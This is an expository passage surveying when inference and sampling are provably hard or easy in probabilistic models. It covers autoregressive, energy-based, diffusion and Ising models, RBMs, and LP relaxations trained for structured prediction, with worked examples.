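These results rely on an assumption slightly stronger than P ≠ NP, that NP-complete problems stay hard even for an algorithm given a helpful string of polynomial size for each input length, prepared with any amount of computation. The string represents the trained weights, so the limits hold however much data and computation went into training.

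An energy-based model can represent the same distribution easily, because its energy function only has to check a given assignment, not find one. Sampling from the model is hard because completing a formula requires a sum over all assignments.

The energy-based language models that Lin and colleagues trained from scratch predicted held-out text worse than comparable autoregressive models. When they instead multiplied a pretrained autoregressive model's probabilities by a learned correction, predictions improved slightly on all three text collections. The correction also added trained parameters, which could explain the improvement, so this result does not show that the autoregressive models had run into the theoretical limit.

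A model can also get around the limit with hidden variables. It first generates a hidden string and then a visible one that depends on it, such as an assignment followed by a formula that the assignment satisfies. Sampling stays easy, but the probability of the visible string becomes a sum over all hidden strings. Language models that reason before they answer have this structure if we consider only the answer, whose probability is a sum over every line of reasoning that could have led to it.

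Lin and colleagues assume that the model can compute its next-token probabilities. In *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling*, Arnon, Bogdanov and colleagues (2026) require only that it can efficiently sample each token given the text so far. Such a model still cannot write a random large number followed by its prime factors, unless factoring is easy. The task becomes trivial if the model writes the factors first and then inserts their product at the front. Private memory that persists between tokens can also help, but they show that k bits of it can reduce the model's size by at most a factor of roughly 2^k, so a few bits make little difference.

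Conditioning a model that satisfies these restrictions can produce a distribution that doesn't. *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (2024) proves that, if P ≠ NP, then for some efficient autoregressive model and some easily checked requirement, no efficient autoregressive model produces exactly the outputs that meet the requirement. Further training therefore can't always replace conditioning.

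In autoregressive models, hardness can show up as a poor fit instead of slow sampling. The architecture keeps next-token probabilities tractable however the model is trained, so if the data distribution has intractable ones, the model will get some of them wrong. How often this happens is unknown. Lin and colleagues leave open whether most sets of strings with efficiently checkable membership are impossible for these models to fit, or only contrived ones.

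### Diffusion models and partial observations

A diffusion model generates an image by starting from random noise and removing it in small steps. Each step uses a score, which is the direction in which the log probability density of the data, blurred with Gaussian noise, rises fastest. A network learns these scores at every level of blur. If the learned scores are accurate on average, the process provably produces samples from nearly the same distribution as the data in polynomial time.

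Much of the practical interest lies in conditioning. A hospital scanner or a damaged photograph supplies a measurement

$$y = Ax + \text{noise},$$

where x is the unknown image and the matrix A describes which combinations of pixels were recorded. Posterior sampling means drawing images from the model's distribution conditional on y. Rejection sampling does this correctly, but its running time grows exponentially with the number of measured values. If a random image matched each value with probability one in ten, independently, 100 values would take 10^100 draws.

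*Diffusion Posterior Sampling is Computationally Intractable* (Gupta, Jalal and colleagues, 2024) shows that no posterior sampling algorithm does much better than rejection sampling in general. The result assumes that one-way functions exist, which is the basic assumption of cryptography and implies P ≠ NP. Under this assumption, there is a distribution whose scores a small network can approximate, which makes ordinary sampling fast, but posterior sampling still takes more than polynomial time. If some one-way function takes exponential time to invert, posterior sampling takes time exponential in the number of measurements, and rejection sampling is close to optimal.

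In the hard distribution, part of x encodes a random string s and the rest encodes f(s), for a one-way function f. Sampling the first part given the second would therefore invert f. The difficult part of the proof is showing that a small network can represent the scores. With a straightforward encoding, many strings contribute to the score at intermediate levels of blur. Gupta and colleagues therefore restrict each coordinate of the second part to a fine grid, and shift the grid by half a step to encode one of the two bit values. Heavy blur erases the grid and leaves a simple distribution. With lighter blur, the first part reveals s, so the network can compute f(s) directly.

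This result is worst-case only in the distribution, which is specially constructed. Once it is fixed, no efficient sampler can be approximately right on even 90% of the measurements that the distribution typically generates. Some assumption about one-way functions is also necessary for hardness of this kind. *How Not to Build Microcrypt* (2026) states a version of the standard converse. If no one-way function could withstand quantum computers, then for any efficient program that outputs a pair of strings, a quantum algorithm could sample the second string given the first, almost correctly on average, for infinitely many input lengths.

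In other hardness proofs, the difficulty comes from the query, not the model. According to *Efficient Approximate Posterior Sampling with Annealed Langevin Monte Carlo* (2025), Bruna and Han proved in 2024 that posterior sampling can be hard even when the model is just a set of fair coins. Reweighting fair coins by a quadratic function of their values gives an Ising model, so the older theorems apply.

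Moitra, Risteski and Rohatgi (2026), in *Steering diffusion models with quadratic rewards*, show that reweighting an easily sampled distribution by a simple quadratic function can make it hard to sample. They take d whole numbers, give each a plus or minus sign by a fair coin flip, and let S be the signed sum. They then multiply the probability of each outcome by exp(−(d + 5)S²). For the numbers 3, 1 and 2, the outcome 3 − 1 − 2 = 0 keeps its full weight, while sums of ±2 lose a factor of e^32. A sample from the reweighted distribution almost always has S = 0 if that is possible, and finding such signs is NP-hard in general. The proof needs exponentially large numbers, so it doesn't rule out an algorithm whose running time grows with the size of the numbers, though Moitra and colleagues doubt that one exists.

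No property of the model alone can guarantee that conditioning is easy. Even if training produced a distribution as simple as a hundred independent fair coins, some queries about it would still be hard to answer.

Restricting the query can restore tractability. Moitra and colleagues prove that reweighting by the exponential of a linear function is always easy for a diffusion model with exact scores. In a second paper, *The tractability landscape of diffusion alignment* (2026), they extend this to convex functions of a few linear combinations of the coordinates. But trained networks have only approximate scores, and both papers leave open the effect of score errors.

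Restricting the distribution can also help. *Posterior Sampling by Combining Diffusion Models with Annealed Langevin Dynamics* (Xun, Gupta and Price, 2025) calls the hard distribution "adversarial, bizarre" and expects real images to be much better behaved. It gives a polynomial-time method for log-concave distributions, where the logarithm of the density curves downward everywhere, which rules out separate peaks. The distribution only has to be log-concave locally if a rough first reconstruction is available, as it often is in medical imaging. A rough estimate even makes a simplified version of the cryptographic example easy, because it reveals which string s is the right one. Xun and colleagues suggest that the hardness may lie entirely in locating the right region. Their theorems assume local log-concavity, though, and whether a given image model has it is an empirical question.

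*Provable Diffusion Posterior Sampling for Bayesian Inversion* (2025) allows several separate peaks, but its error bound depends on how large the mismatch between the measurement and the model's distribution can be. *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models* (2026) still presents the 2024 theorem as describing the general case. In practice, the standard method replaces the intractable term with the likelihood of the measurement at a single denoised guess. Gupta and colleagues concede that such approximations seem to work fairly well and conclude that any explanation must depend on properties of the data.

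### What is in dispute for each query

The claim that a trained model avoids the hard regime has a different content for each query.

| Query | Autoregressive and diffusion models | Energy-based models | The claim about a trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draw a sample | Easy by construction (for diffusion, if the scores are accurate) | Hard in the worst case | Some efficient sampler works at the parameters that training reaches |
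| Estimate a probability to within an additive error | Easy, by counting samples | Hard in the worst case | Follows if sampling is easy |
| Estimate a probability to within a factor | Easy for common events, hard in the worst case for rare ones | Hard in the worst case | For a stated rare event, the weights have structure that an algorithm can use to estimate its probability |
| Condition on an event | Easy for common events and given beginnings of a text, hard in the worst case otherwise | Hard in the worst case | For a stated class of events, an efficient algorithm samples what produced them |

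For language and diffusion models, only the last two rows are in dispute, and the third matters most for estimating the probability of rare outputs from the weights. For energy-based models such as RBMs, all four rows are open. Evidence about one query does not necessarily carry over to another. If Gibbs sampling mixes quickly in a trained RBM, additive estimates are also easy, but the same chain may mix slowly once some visible units are held fixed.

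## Correlation decay and fast mixing: parameters for which inference is provably easy

Inference is provably easy in many models with correlation decay. In *Learning graphical models from the Glauber dynamics*, Bresler, Gamarnik and Shah (2014) informally describe this property as any two variables becoming independent as the distance between them in the graph grows. They note that most efficient samplers need some version of it.

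In a line of Ising spins with no fields, where each spin is coupled to the next with strength J, the average product of two spins r steps apart is tanh(J)^r. The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, lies between −1 and 1, so this correlation shrinks towards zero as r grows. With J = 0.5, it is 0.46 for neighbouring spins and about 0.0004 for spins ten steps apart.

### Weak and strong spatial mixing

The definitions of correlation decay that support theorems fix many variables at once. Decay between pairs is not enough, because a variable can be nearly independent of each distant variable and still depend on all of them together. *Fast mixing and thermal phases from strong decay of correlations* (Yin and Khemani, 2026) sets out the two standard definitions for models on a lattice.

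Weak spatial mixing holds if, for any two ways of fixing the variables in a set C at distance r from a region A, the difference between the resulting distributions on A shrinks quickly as r grows.

Strong spatial mixing requires that if we fix all the variables around a box and then change just one of them, the effect shrinks exponentially with distance from the changed variable. This must hold even for variables right next to the rest of the fixed boundary, so influence can't travel along the boundary either.

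Physicists believe that the three-dimensional Ising model can have one of the two properties without the other. When the temperature is low (so the couplings are strong), the field favours +1, and the spins along one face of a box are fixed at −1, a thin layer of −1 spins forms along that face. At certain field strengths, two thicknesses of the layer are equally likely, and correlations can extend far along the face, although spins deep inside the box are unaffected.

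On lattices, strong spatial mixing guarantees that Gibbs sampling needs only on the order of n log n single-variable updates for n variables. Yin and Khemani prove that mixing is also polynomial under a weaker condition. The model must be connected to one with independent variables by a smooth path, and at every point on the path, no setting of a distant set of variables, however atypical, can have much effect on a small region. Gradient training also starts near independence and moves in small steps, but the theorem requires short-range interactions on a lattice of fixed dimension, which excludes RBMs because every hidden unit can interact with every visible one.

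### Local computation

Correlation decay lets an algorithm estimate a variable's marginal from a small neighbourhood around it. The algorithm cuts the graph r steps from the variable, assigns arbitrary values at the cut, and computes the marginal using only the part inside. If influence shrinks by a constant factor with each step, r only needs to be proportional to log n for an error of 1/n.

Anari, Liu and Oveis Gharan explain in *Spectral Independence in High-Dimensional Expanders and Applications to the Hardcore Model* (2020) that estimating the partition function requires roughly this accuracy. For example, when Z counts independent sets, the empty set has probability 1/Z. That probability is a product of n factors, each of which is the probability that the next node is out of the set given that all earlier nodes are out. If every factor has a relative error well below 1/n, the product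 is accurate too.

When every node has a bounded number of neighbours, a neighbourhood of logarithmic depth contains only polynomially many nodes. If the degree grows with n, the same method needs a quasi-polynomial number of operations, which grows roughly like n to the power log n.

### Dobrushin's condition for Ising models

In 1968 Roland Dobrushin gave a condition that anyone can check by adding up couplings. It uses the influence of spin j on spin i, which is the largest change in the probability that i comes up +1 when j flips and all other spins stay the same. If the other spins and the field push spin i with total strength m, the change has size

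$$\tfrac12\big|\tanh(m+J_{ij})-\tanh(m-J_{ij})\big|\;\le\;\tanh|J_{ij}|,$$

with equality at m = 0. The condition requires that the influences on each spin add up to less than 1:

$$\sum_j \tanh|J_{ij}|<1\quad\text{for every } i.$$

*A Spectral Condition for Spectral Gap* (Eldan, Koehler and Zeitouni, 2020) states it in a slightly stricter form, with |J| in place of tanh|J|.

Gibbs sampling is fast under this condition because differences between starting configurations die out quickly. Suppose two copies of the sampler start from different configurations but redraw the same spin at each step with the same random number. If the copies disagree only at spin j, redrawing j removes the disagreement, and redrawing a neighbour i creates a new one with probability at most tanh|J_ij|. If α is the largest of the sums, each step therefore multiplies the expected number of disagreements by at most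 1 − (1 − α)/n.

Each spin on a square grid has four neighbours. With J = 0.2 the sum is 4 × 0.197 = 0.79, so the condition holds, and the argument guarantees that a 100 by 100 grid mixes after about 50 redraws per spin. With J = 0.3 the sum is 4 × 0.291 = 1.17, so the condition fails.

Sampling is still fast at J = 0.3. *Computational Transition at the Uniqueness Threshold* (Sly, 2010) reports a sharper theorem for ferromagnetic models, proved by Elchanan Mossel and Allan Sly, that requires only (D − 1) tanh J < 1 on graphs of maximum degree D. On the grid, the left side is 3 × 0.291 = 0.87. The condition holds up to about J = 0.35, but sampling stays fast up to the critical coupling of about 0.44. According to *Critical Ising on the square lattice mixes in polynomial time* (2010), below the critical coupling the inverse spectral gap, which measures how many sweeps the sampler needs before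 its state is nearly independent of where it started, stays bounded however large the grid. At the critical coupling it grows polynomially with the side length, and above it, on a grid with free boundaries, it grows exponentially.

Failing Dobrushin's condition is therefore only weak evidence that inference is hard, but satisfying it guarantees that inference stays easy after conditioning on any values of individual spins, even values with probability 2^-100. This is because fixing some spins leaves the couplings among the others unchanged and only adds fields, which do not affect the condition. The guarantee does not cover conditioning on events that depend on many spins at once, such as the output of a circuit. Autoregressive models have no such guarantee, even for conditioning on individual variables.

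### A sharp threshold for independent sets

For independent sets, theorists know exactly where the worst case changes from easy to hard. The hard-core model gives each independent set I the weight λ^|I|, where λ > 0 is the fugacity. Setting λ = 1 makes all independent sets equally likely, and larger values favour larger sets.

The threshold comes from a calculation on a tree. Let R be the odds that a node is in the set, counting only the part of the tree below it. The node can be in the set only if all its children are out, so

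$$R=\lambda\prod_{\text{children } c}\frac{1}{1+R_c}.$$

In a tree where every node has D neighbours, each node below the root has D − 1 children. Deep inside the tree, R settles at a value that satisfies R = λ/(1 + R)^(D−1), provided the influence of the leaves dies out. Near that value, a small change in the odds of all the children changes their parent's odds by a factor of

$$(D-1)\,\frac{R}{1+R}.$$

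If λ = 1 and D = 5, the equilibrium is R = 0.325 and the factor is 0.98, so a disturbance at the leaves fades on its way up. With D = 6 the equilibrium is R = 0.285 and the factor is 1.11, so the disturbance grows. Setting the factor to 1 and solving for λ gives the threshold

$$\lambda_c(D)=\frac{(D-1)^{D-1}}{(D-2)^{D}},$$

which is 1.05 for D = 5 and 0.76 for D = 6. For large D it is close to e/D.

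In 2006 Dror Weitz extended this result from trees to all graphs. He built a tree of the paths that start at a chosen node and never revisit a node, fixing suitable values where a path would close a loop. He showed that the recursion on this tree gives the chosen node's exact marginal in the original graph. As *Spatial Mixing for Independent Sets in Poisson Random Trees* (2015) explains, the regular tree is the worst case. Below the regular tree's threshold, every graph of the same maximum degree has strong spatial mixing, so cutting off Weitz's tree at logarithmic depth gives an efficient algorithm.

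A polynomial-time algorithm can still be too slow to use. If influence shrinks by a factor of 0.98 per level and each node has four children, reaching an error of 1/n takes a tree of about n^70 nodes. At degree 3, the same estimate gives about n^1.5. Gibbs sampling is much faster near the threshold. *A simple proof of rapid mixing on random regular graphs beyond uniqueness* (Göbel, Jenssen and colleagues, 2026) reviews a long line of work proving that it needs only on the order of n log n steps below the threshold.

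Sly proved that, unless NP = RP, no efficient algorithm can approximate Z to any desired accuracy on all graphs of maximum degree D when λ is slightly above the threshold. He also proved hardness for λ = 1 at every maximum degree from 6 up, with help from a computer. Approximately counting independent sets is therefore easy up to maximum degree 5 and NP-hard from 6. Sly and Nike Sun, among others, later extended the hardness result to values of λ further above the threshold.

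Sly's proof builds hard graphs from random bipartite ones, whose nodes form two sides with edges only between them. Above the threshold, a typical independent set in such a graph lies mostly on one side, so the graph acts as a two-position switch. Sly replaces each node of another graph H with a switch and connects neighbouring switches so that they tend to take opposite positions. Most of the probability then falls on the settings in which as many neighbouring pairs as possible are in opposite positions. Finding such a setting is the MAX-CUT problem, which is NP-hard.

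A reduction from MAX-CUT also shows hardness for antiferromagnetic Ising models. *Fast Mixing in Sparse Random Ising Models* (2024) notes that sampling on graphs where every node has D neighbours becomes NP-hard once the coupling strength passes a critical value of about 1/D. On a graph of degree 100, a coupling of −0.02 is past that value. As with counting independent sets, the difficulty comes from the graph rather than the weights.

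The worst graph of each degree sets the threshold, and inference on many other graphs stays easy above it. *Improved Mixing Condition on the Grid for Counting and Sampling Independent Sets* (2011) uses the structure of the square grid to prove strong spatial mixing at larger λ than the grid's degree alone guarantees. For typical random graphs in which every node has D neighbours, Chen and colleagues proved fast mixing for λ up to the order of 1/√D in *Rapid Mixing on Random Regular Graphs beyond Uniqueness* (2025). Göbel and colleagues prove a version that holds for λ up to almost 1/(2√(D − 1) − 1). At D = 100 this bound is 0.053, compared with a worst-case threshold of 0.028, and at D = 10,000 it is about 18 times the threshold.

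Chen and colleagues conclude that both tasks, sampling and counting, are fundamentally easier on typical graphs than on the worst ones. This is somewhat encouraging for trained models because it proves that an instance past a worst-case threshold is not necessarily hard. However, random regular graphs resemble trained networks no more closely than Sly's constructions do.

### Spectral conditions for dense models

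Dobrushin's condition adds up absolute values, so it does badly when each variable has many weak couplings of both signs. The standard example in physics is the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model, in which every pair of spins has a random coupling drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance β²/n. With n = 10,000 and β = 0.2, a typical coupling has size 0.0016, but the absolute values of a spin's couplings add up to about 16.

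Many of these couplings cancel. The eigenvalues of the coupling matrix account for this, since they measure how strongly the couplings reinforce one another along any collective pattern of spins. Eldan and colleagues proved that Gibbs sampling mixes in polynomial time whenever

$$\lambda_{\max}(J)-\lambda_{\min}(J)<1,$$

where the two terms are the largest and smallest eigenvalues. Only their difference matters because adding a constant to the diagonal of the matrix multiplies every configuration's weight by the same number. In the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model the eigenvalues run from about −2β to 2β, so β = 0.2 gives a spread of 0.8 and the condition holds.

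Neither condition implies the other. On a large square grid, the eigenvalues run from −4J to 4J, so the spectral condition holds only up to J = 0.125, half the limit for Dobrushin's condition.

In general the limit of 1 can't be raised. Kunisky argued for this in *Optimality of Glauber dynamics for general-purpose Ising model sampling* (2023), relying on a conjecture about random matrices. Galanis and colleagues then reached the same conclusion from the standard assumption that NP differs from RP. Koehler, Lee and Risteski prove in *Sampling Approximately Low-Rank Ising Models* (2022) that a single very large negative eigenvalue is enough for hardness, using much the same signed sum as Moitra and colleagues.

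The hardness at spreads just above 1 is again a worst case. *Estimating Ising Models in Total Variation Distance* (2025) reports an algorithm that samples the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model for every β below 1, where the spread can be almost 4. The algorithm differs from Gibbs sampling, and its guarantee uses a looser measure of closeness that tolerates a small fraction of wrong spins.

Sampling can also be hard on random instances. Huang, Perkins and Potechin (2024), in *Hardness of sampling for the anti-ferromagnetic Ising model on random graphs*, study sparse random graphs with a large average degree. Once a suitably scaled coupling strength exceeds 1, no stable algorithm (one whose output changes little when its input changes slightly) samples correctly on typical graphs. Efficient algorithms can still find nearly optimal configurations of these models, so sampling is the harder task.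 The theorem does not rule out an unstable algorithm that samples correctly.

### Restricted Boltzmann machines

There are few proofs about mixing in RBMs. In 2016 Christopher Tosh showed that alternating Gibbs sampling, which redraws one whole layer at a time, mixes in logarithmic time if the largest sum of absolute weights at any visible unit times the largest such sum at any hidden unit is less than 4. In an RBM with 784 visible units, 500 hidden units and weights of equal size, each weight would have to be smaller than about 0.0032 to meet this condition.

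Kwon, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *A phase transition in sampling from Restricted Boltzmann Machines*, study a very simple family in which both layers have n units with values 0 and 1, there are no biases, and every weight equals c/n. Tosh's condition covers c between −2 and 2. Kwon and colleagues prove that the mixing time is logarithmic in n when c is above a critical value of about −5.87, polynomial at that value, and exponential below it.

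A short calculation shows why. If a fraction x of one layer is on, each unit in the other layer turns on with probability 1/(1 + exp(−cx)), and for large n the fraction that turns on is close to this probability. Repeating this step simulates the sampler without its noise. For c above the critical value, the fractions settle at a single point. At c = −8, they end up alternating between about 3% in one layer and 44% in the other. Either layer can be the one that is mostly off, and the sampler takes exponentially long to switch between these two states.

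With n = 784, the weights at c = −8 are only −0.01. Mixing can still be slow with weights this small, because the effects of hundreds of them combine.

Positive weights behave differently. Feng, Guo and Yang (2026), in *Rapid Mixing in Positively Weighted Restricted Boltzmann Machines*, prove that alternating Gibbs sampling mixes in a number of steps polynomial in log n if no bias is negative and each weight is either zero or at least some fixed positive constant. They set no upper limit on the weights, and they believe the lower limit is an artefact of the proof. For units with values 0 and 1, positive weights and biases all make 1 more likely, so the likely configurations form a single group.

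Feng and colleagues contrast this with negative weights, for which they say sampling is NP-hard past a critical threshold. But the theorems they cite concern general graphs, and an RBM's graph is bipartite. With very strong negative weights and no biases, an RBM becomes the hard-core model on a bipartite graph at λ = 1, and Feng and colleagues describe counting independent sets in bipartite graphs as only conjectured to be hard. Long and Servedio's NP-hardness result for RBMs needs weights of both signs, because the largest value of the exponent is obvious when all weights have the same sign. Ordinary training doesn't constrain the signs, so the theorem for positive weights does not cover a typical trained RBM, and the speed at which its sampler mixes has to be measured.

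### Easy inference without correlation decay

Ferromagnetic Ising models are tractable at every temperature if all the fields point the same way. Above the critical coupling on a grid, Gibbs sampling gets stuck among mostly-up or mostly-down configurations, as it did on the triangle with couplings of +5, but Mark Jerrum and Alistair Sinclair gave a polynomial-time algorithm in 1993 that works on any graph. *On sampling two spin models using the local connective constant* (2024) therefore states that the ferromagnetic Ising model has no hardness region.

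Their method replaces spins with sets of edges. A product of two spins is always +1 or −1, so each edge's weight equals cosh J · (1 + x_u x_v tanh J), where cosh J is the average of e^J and e^−J. Multiplying these out and summing over the spins cancels every set of edges that touches some node an odd number of times. With no fields and the same coupling on all m edges, this leaves

$$Z=2^n(\cosh J)^m\sum_{F}(\tanh J)^{|F|},$$

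where F runs over the sets of edges that meet each node an even number of times. A triangle has two such sets, the empty one and all three edges, so Z = 8 cosh³J · (1 + tanh³J). At J = −1 this gives 16.4, the same as the direct sum over eight configurations.

If J is positive (the ferromagnetic case), every term is positive and can serve as the weight of a set of edges. Jerrum and Sinclair proved that a Markov chain on these sets mixes in polynomial time. If J is negative, loops of odd length can contribute negative terms (−0.44 for the triangle at J = −1), which can't serve as probabilities. Sly cites the ferromagnetic case to warn that slow mixing does not by itself imply hardness, and adds that a ferromagnet's most likely configurations are trivial to find.

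Inference is also easy on trees, at any coupling strength. In the hard-core model with λ = 1 on a tree of degree 6, correlation decay fails because the leaves influence the root at any depth, but the recursion used to show this also computes the root's exact odds in one pass. In *Learning High-Dimensional Mixtures of Graphical Models*, Anandkumar, Hsu and colleagues (2018) attribute the tractability of inference on trees to belief propagation, the general form of this recursion. Even Gibbs sampling can stay fast on a tree above λ_c, up to a second, higher threshold. Mossel, Weitz and Wormald explain in *On the hardness of sampling independent sets beyond the tree threshold* that removing a single node, such as the root, splits a tree into separate pieces, whereas random graphs have no such nodes.

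The RBMs of Kwon and colleagues combine exponentially slow Gibbs sampling with easy inference. Because all the weights are equal, only the number of active hidden units matters, and the partition function reduces to

$$Z=\sum_{j=0}^{n}\binom{n}{j}\big(1+e^{cj/n}\big)^n .$$

For n = 784 the sum has 785 terms. To draw a fair sample, one picks j with probability proportional to its term, switches on j randomly chosen hidden units, and then draws the visible layer. This method works just as well at c = −8, where the Gibbs sampler is stuck.

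The shortcut depends on a symmetry that training normally breaks by giving different units different weights. A trained RBM on which Gibbs sampling is slow may or may not have some other structure that a better algorithm could use.

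## Does training with approximate inference push parameters towards easy instances?

Training itself might supply such structure. Many training methods run an approximate inference algorithm at every step, and the parameters they produce may come to suit that algorithm. The argument is that where the algorithm gives wrong answers at the current parameters, the loss is high or the gradient is wrong, so the parameters keep changing until they reach values at which the algorithm works. Inference at those values would then be easy, because the algorithm is fast.

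However, a high loss pushes the parameters out of the region where the algorithm fails, while a wrong gradient may push them further in. The argument therefore holds only if inference errors raise the loss that training minimises. The clearest example of this comes from structured prediction.

### Linear-programming relaxation

Structured prediction means predicting many linked labels at once, such as whether each pixel of a photograph belongs to a horse or to the background. The model scores each labelling by adding up scores for single labels and pairs of labels, and predicts the highest-scoring one. That labelling is the most likely configuration of an MRF whose weights depend on the input, and finding it is NP-hard in general.

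To set up the relaxation, write a labelling as a long list μ of zeros and ones. The entry μ_i(a) is 1 if variable i takes the value a, and μ_ij(a, b) is 1 if i takes a and j takes b. If θ lists the local scores in the same order, the total score is the weighted sum θ·μ. The entries must satisfy

$$\sum_a \mu_i(a)=1,\qquad \sum_b \mu_{ij}(a,b)=\mu_i(a).$$

The original problem is to find the highest-scoring labelling, written as a list of zeros and ones. The linear-programming (LP) relaxation also allows fractions between 0 and 1, which lets an efficient algorithm find the optimum. Every labelling is still allowed, so the relaxed optimum scores at least as high as the best labelling. If the relaxed optimum consists only of zeros and ones, it is the exact answer, and the relaxation is called tight.

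Suppose three binary labels score one point for each pair that differs. At least two of the labels must match, so no labelling scores more than 2. The relaxation can make every label half 0 and half 1, and split each pair evenly between (0, 1) and (1, 0). These pair values are consistent with the label values, so the constraints hold, and all three pairs score a full point, for a total of 3. The excess of 1 over the best labelling is the integrality gap.

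On real tasks, the LP relaxation is tight far more often than the worst case suggests. *Train and Test Tightness of LP Relaxations in Structured Prediction* (Meshi, London and colleagues, 2019) cites a 2006 study of word alignment in which the relaxation was tight on about 80% of test instances and only 0.2% of all values were fractional. The models in such studies did not belong to any family known to be tractable.

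### Relaxed training and the integrality gap

An earlier version of the same work, by Meshi, Mahdavi and colleagues (2015), explains this tightness as a by-product of training. For one training example, let μ_T be the correct labelling, μ_I the labelling with the highest score and μ_L the relaxed optimum. Then

$$\underbrace{\theta\cdot(\mu_L-\mu_T)}_{\text{relaxed hinge}}=\underbrace{\theta\cdot(\mu_L-\mu_I)}_{\text{integrality gap}}+\underbrace{\theta\cdot(\mu_I-\mu_T)}_{\text{exact hinge}},$$

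and none of the three terms is negative. Relaxed training minimises the sum over all examples of

$$\max_{\mu}\big[\theta\cdot(\mu-\mu_T)+\ell\cdot\mu\big],$$

where μ ranges over everything the relaxation admits and ℓ gives wrong labels a bonus, so that the correct labelling has to win by a margin. This loss is at least as large as the relaxed hinge, which is at least as large as the gap. If training lowers the loss on an example to 0.1, the gap on that example is at most 0.1.

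Exact training takes the maximum over real labellings only, so it lowers a bound on the exact hinge but not on the relaxed hinge, which can stay large. The gap is the difference between the two hinges.

A relaxation is tight only when the gap is exactly zero, so a small gap is not enough. For example, halving every weight halves the gap but leaves the same instances fractional. The bound guarantees tightness only if the loss falls to zero, which rarely happens on real data. Experiments are therefore needed to measure how often relaxed training makes the relaxation tight.

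### Experiments on trained predictors

Meshi and colleagues cite two earlier comparisons. In a 2009 study of dependency parsing, which finds the grammatical links between words in a sentence, the relaxation had integral solutions (all zeros and ones) on 92.88% of instances after relaxed training and 83.47% after exact training. In a 2008 study that assigned several labels at once to items in the Yeast dataset, the figures were 99.57% after relaxed training and 17.7% after exact training.

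Their own experiments on Yeast showed the same pattern. Almost 100% of solutions were integral after relaxed training, and close to none were after exact training. With 20 random weight vectors, the relaxation was never tight. Since the data and the family of models were the same, the difference must come from the training method. This is the best direct evidence that training can adapt parameters to an inference algorithm.

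Yeast has only 14 labels, though, so a program could find the best labelling by trying all 16,384. Exact training led to parameters on which one algorithm fails, but inference with those parameters was still easy.

When Meshi and colleagues replaced the correct labels with random ones, in similar proportions, relaxed training again made every training instance tight, although accuracy collapsed. Their equation predicts this, because it only requires μ_T to consist of zeros and ones. They conclude that tightness does not depend on accuracy. The tightness may also have a simpler cause. Random labels carry no information about the input, so a model trained on them may learn little except which labels are common, and most algorithms would find inference in such a model easy.

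On two other datasets, the training method hardly mattered. On Scene, which has six labels, relaxed and exact training both gave tight relaxations on almost every instance. Meshi and colleagues suspected that the input determined most labels individually, so the pairwise scores had little effect. After exact training, 65% of the variables had an individual score that outweighed all opposing pairwise scores combined. To test this explanation, they added random noise to the input so that the model had to rely more on the pairwise scores. Exact training then produced a large gap and fewer tight instances, while relaxed training kept almost all of them tight.

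The remaining dataset has 328 photographs of horses, with about 58,000 binary variables per image. Both methods again gave mostly tight relaxations, but here individual scores dominated for only 1.2% of the variables. Meshi and colleagues believe the learned models were close to balanced, though none was exactly balanced. In a balanced model, swapping the meaning of 0 and 1 for some variables makes every coupling favour agreement, which guarantees a tight relaxation. Neighbouring pixels usually belong to the same object, so the data may have made these instances easy whatever the training method.

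### From training examples to new ones

A relaxation that is tight on the training examples might still fail on new ones. Meshi and colleagues prove a bound on how often this happens, and the 2019 version states it with explicit constants. If the model has d weights and m training examples, then with probability at least 1 − δ the chance of a fractional solution on a new example is at most

$$\text{(average training penalty)}+\frac{8}{m}+2\sqrt{\frac{d\ln(mBR/\gamma)+\ln(2/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

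B and R limit the lengths of the feature vector and the weight vector. The penalty for a training example is 1 if a fractional solution scores higher than the best labelling, 0 if the best labelling scores higher than every fractional solution by at least γ, and between 0 and 1 if its margin is smaller. Computing the penalty is generally hard because it requires finding the best labelling.

With 1,000 weights, a million examples and BR/γ = 100, the last term is about 0.19, so a relaxation that is tight with margin γ on every training example could still fail to be tight on about 19% of new ones. With 50 training images, as in the horse experiment, the bound exceeds 1, so it gives no guarantee. In practice, tightness carried over to new examples much better than the bound guarantees, and on Yeast the training and test figures were almost the same. Meshi and colleagues note that the theorem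 could extend to scores computed by a deep network under some smoothness assumptions, but a bound that grows with the number of weights would require an enormous amount of data.

The 2019 version also proves a bound that one can compute without solving the hard problem. The distance between the relaxed and exact solutions, averaged over new examples, is at most twice the average relaxed training loss, plus a term that shrinks with more data. For example, if the average loss is 0.05, the average distance is at most 0.10 plus that term, on a scale where 1 means that every label differs.

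Both guarantees assume that new examples come from the same distribution as the training examples. They do not cover inputs an adversary chose, or conditions that almost never occurred in training.

Tightness also concerns only the most likely configuration. Multiplying every score by ten leaves a tight relaxation tight, but it can cause a Gibbs sampler that mixed quickly to get stuck. A model can therefore pass all of these tests and still be hard to sample from.

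### Where the argument fails

Relaxed training can settle on parameters at which the relaxation is not tight. In a counterexample from Meshi and colleagues, the input is three numbers, the output is three binary labels, and the model has a single weight w:

$$\text{score}=x_1y_1+x_2y_2+x_3y_3+w\cdot(\text{number of pairs that differ}).$$

There are two training examples, both with the correct output (1, 1, 0). The first has the input (2, 2, 2) and the second (0, 0, 0). For simplicity, the bonus ℓ is zero.

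On the first example, the correct labelling scores 4 + 2w and (1, 1, 1) scores 6. Setting every label to one half scores 3 + 3w. The relaxed hinge is therefore 2 − 2w for w between 0 and 1, and w − 1 above that. On the second example, the correct labelling scores 2w and the all-halves solution scores 3w, so the relaxed hinge is w. The total loss is 2 − w up to w = 1 and 2w − 1 beyond it, so it is lowest at w = 1.

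At w = 1 the model gives the correct labelling the top score on both examples, so the exact hinge is zero. But the second example is now the triangle described earlier, with a relaxed score of 3 and a true maximum of 2. Training does not lower w to fix this, because that would raise the loss on the first example more than it would reduce it on the second. Meshi and colleagues call the task "far from natural", since two very different inputs share an output, but it still refutes any claim that relaxed training always ends at a tight relaxation.

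In other problems, no parameters suit both the algorithm and the data. *Structured Learning with Approximate Inference* (Kulesza and Pereira, 2007) constructs such a problem from three nodes in a triangle. The first node can take the label A or B, the second B or C, and the third C or A. Each pair of nodes has one label in common, and there is a reward if both nodes take it, which only one pair can do at a time. The reward is a positive weight multiplied by an input number. The inputs are (4, 3, 3), (3, 4, 3) and (3, 3, 4), and in the correct answer the pair with the largest number always takes its shared label.

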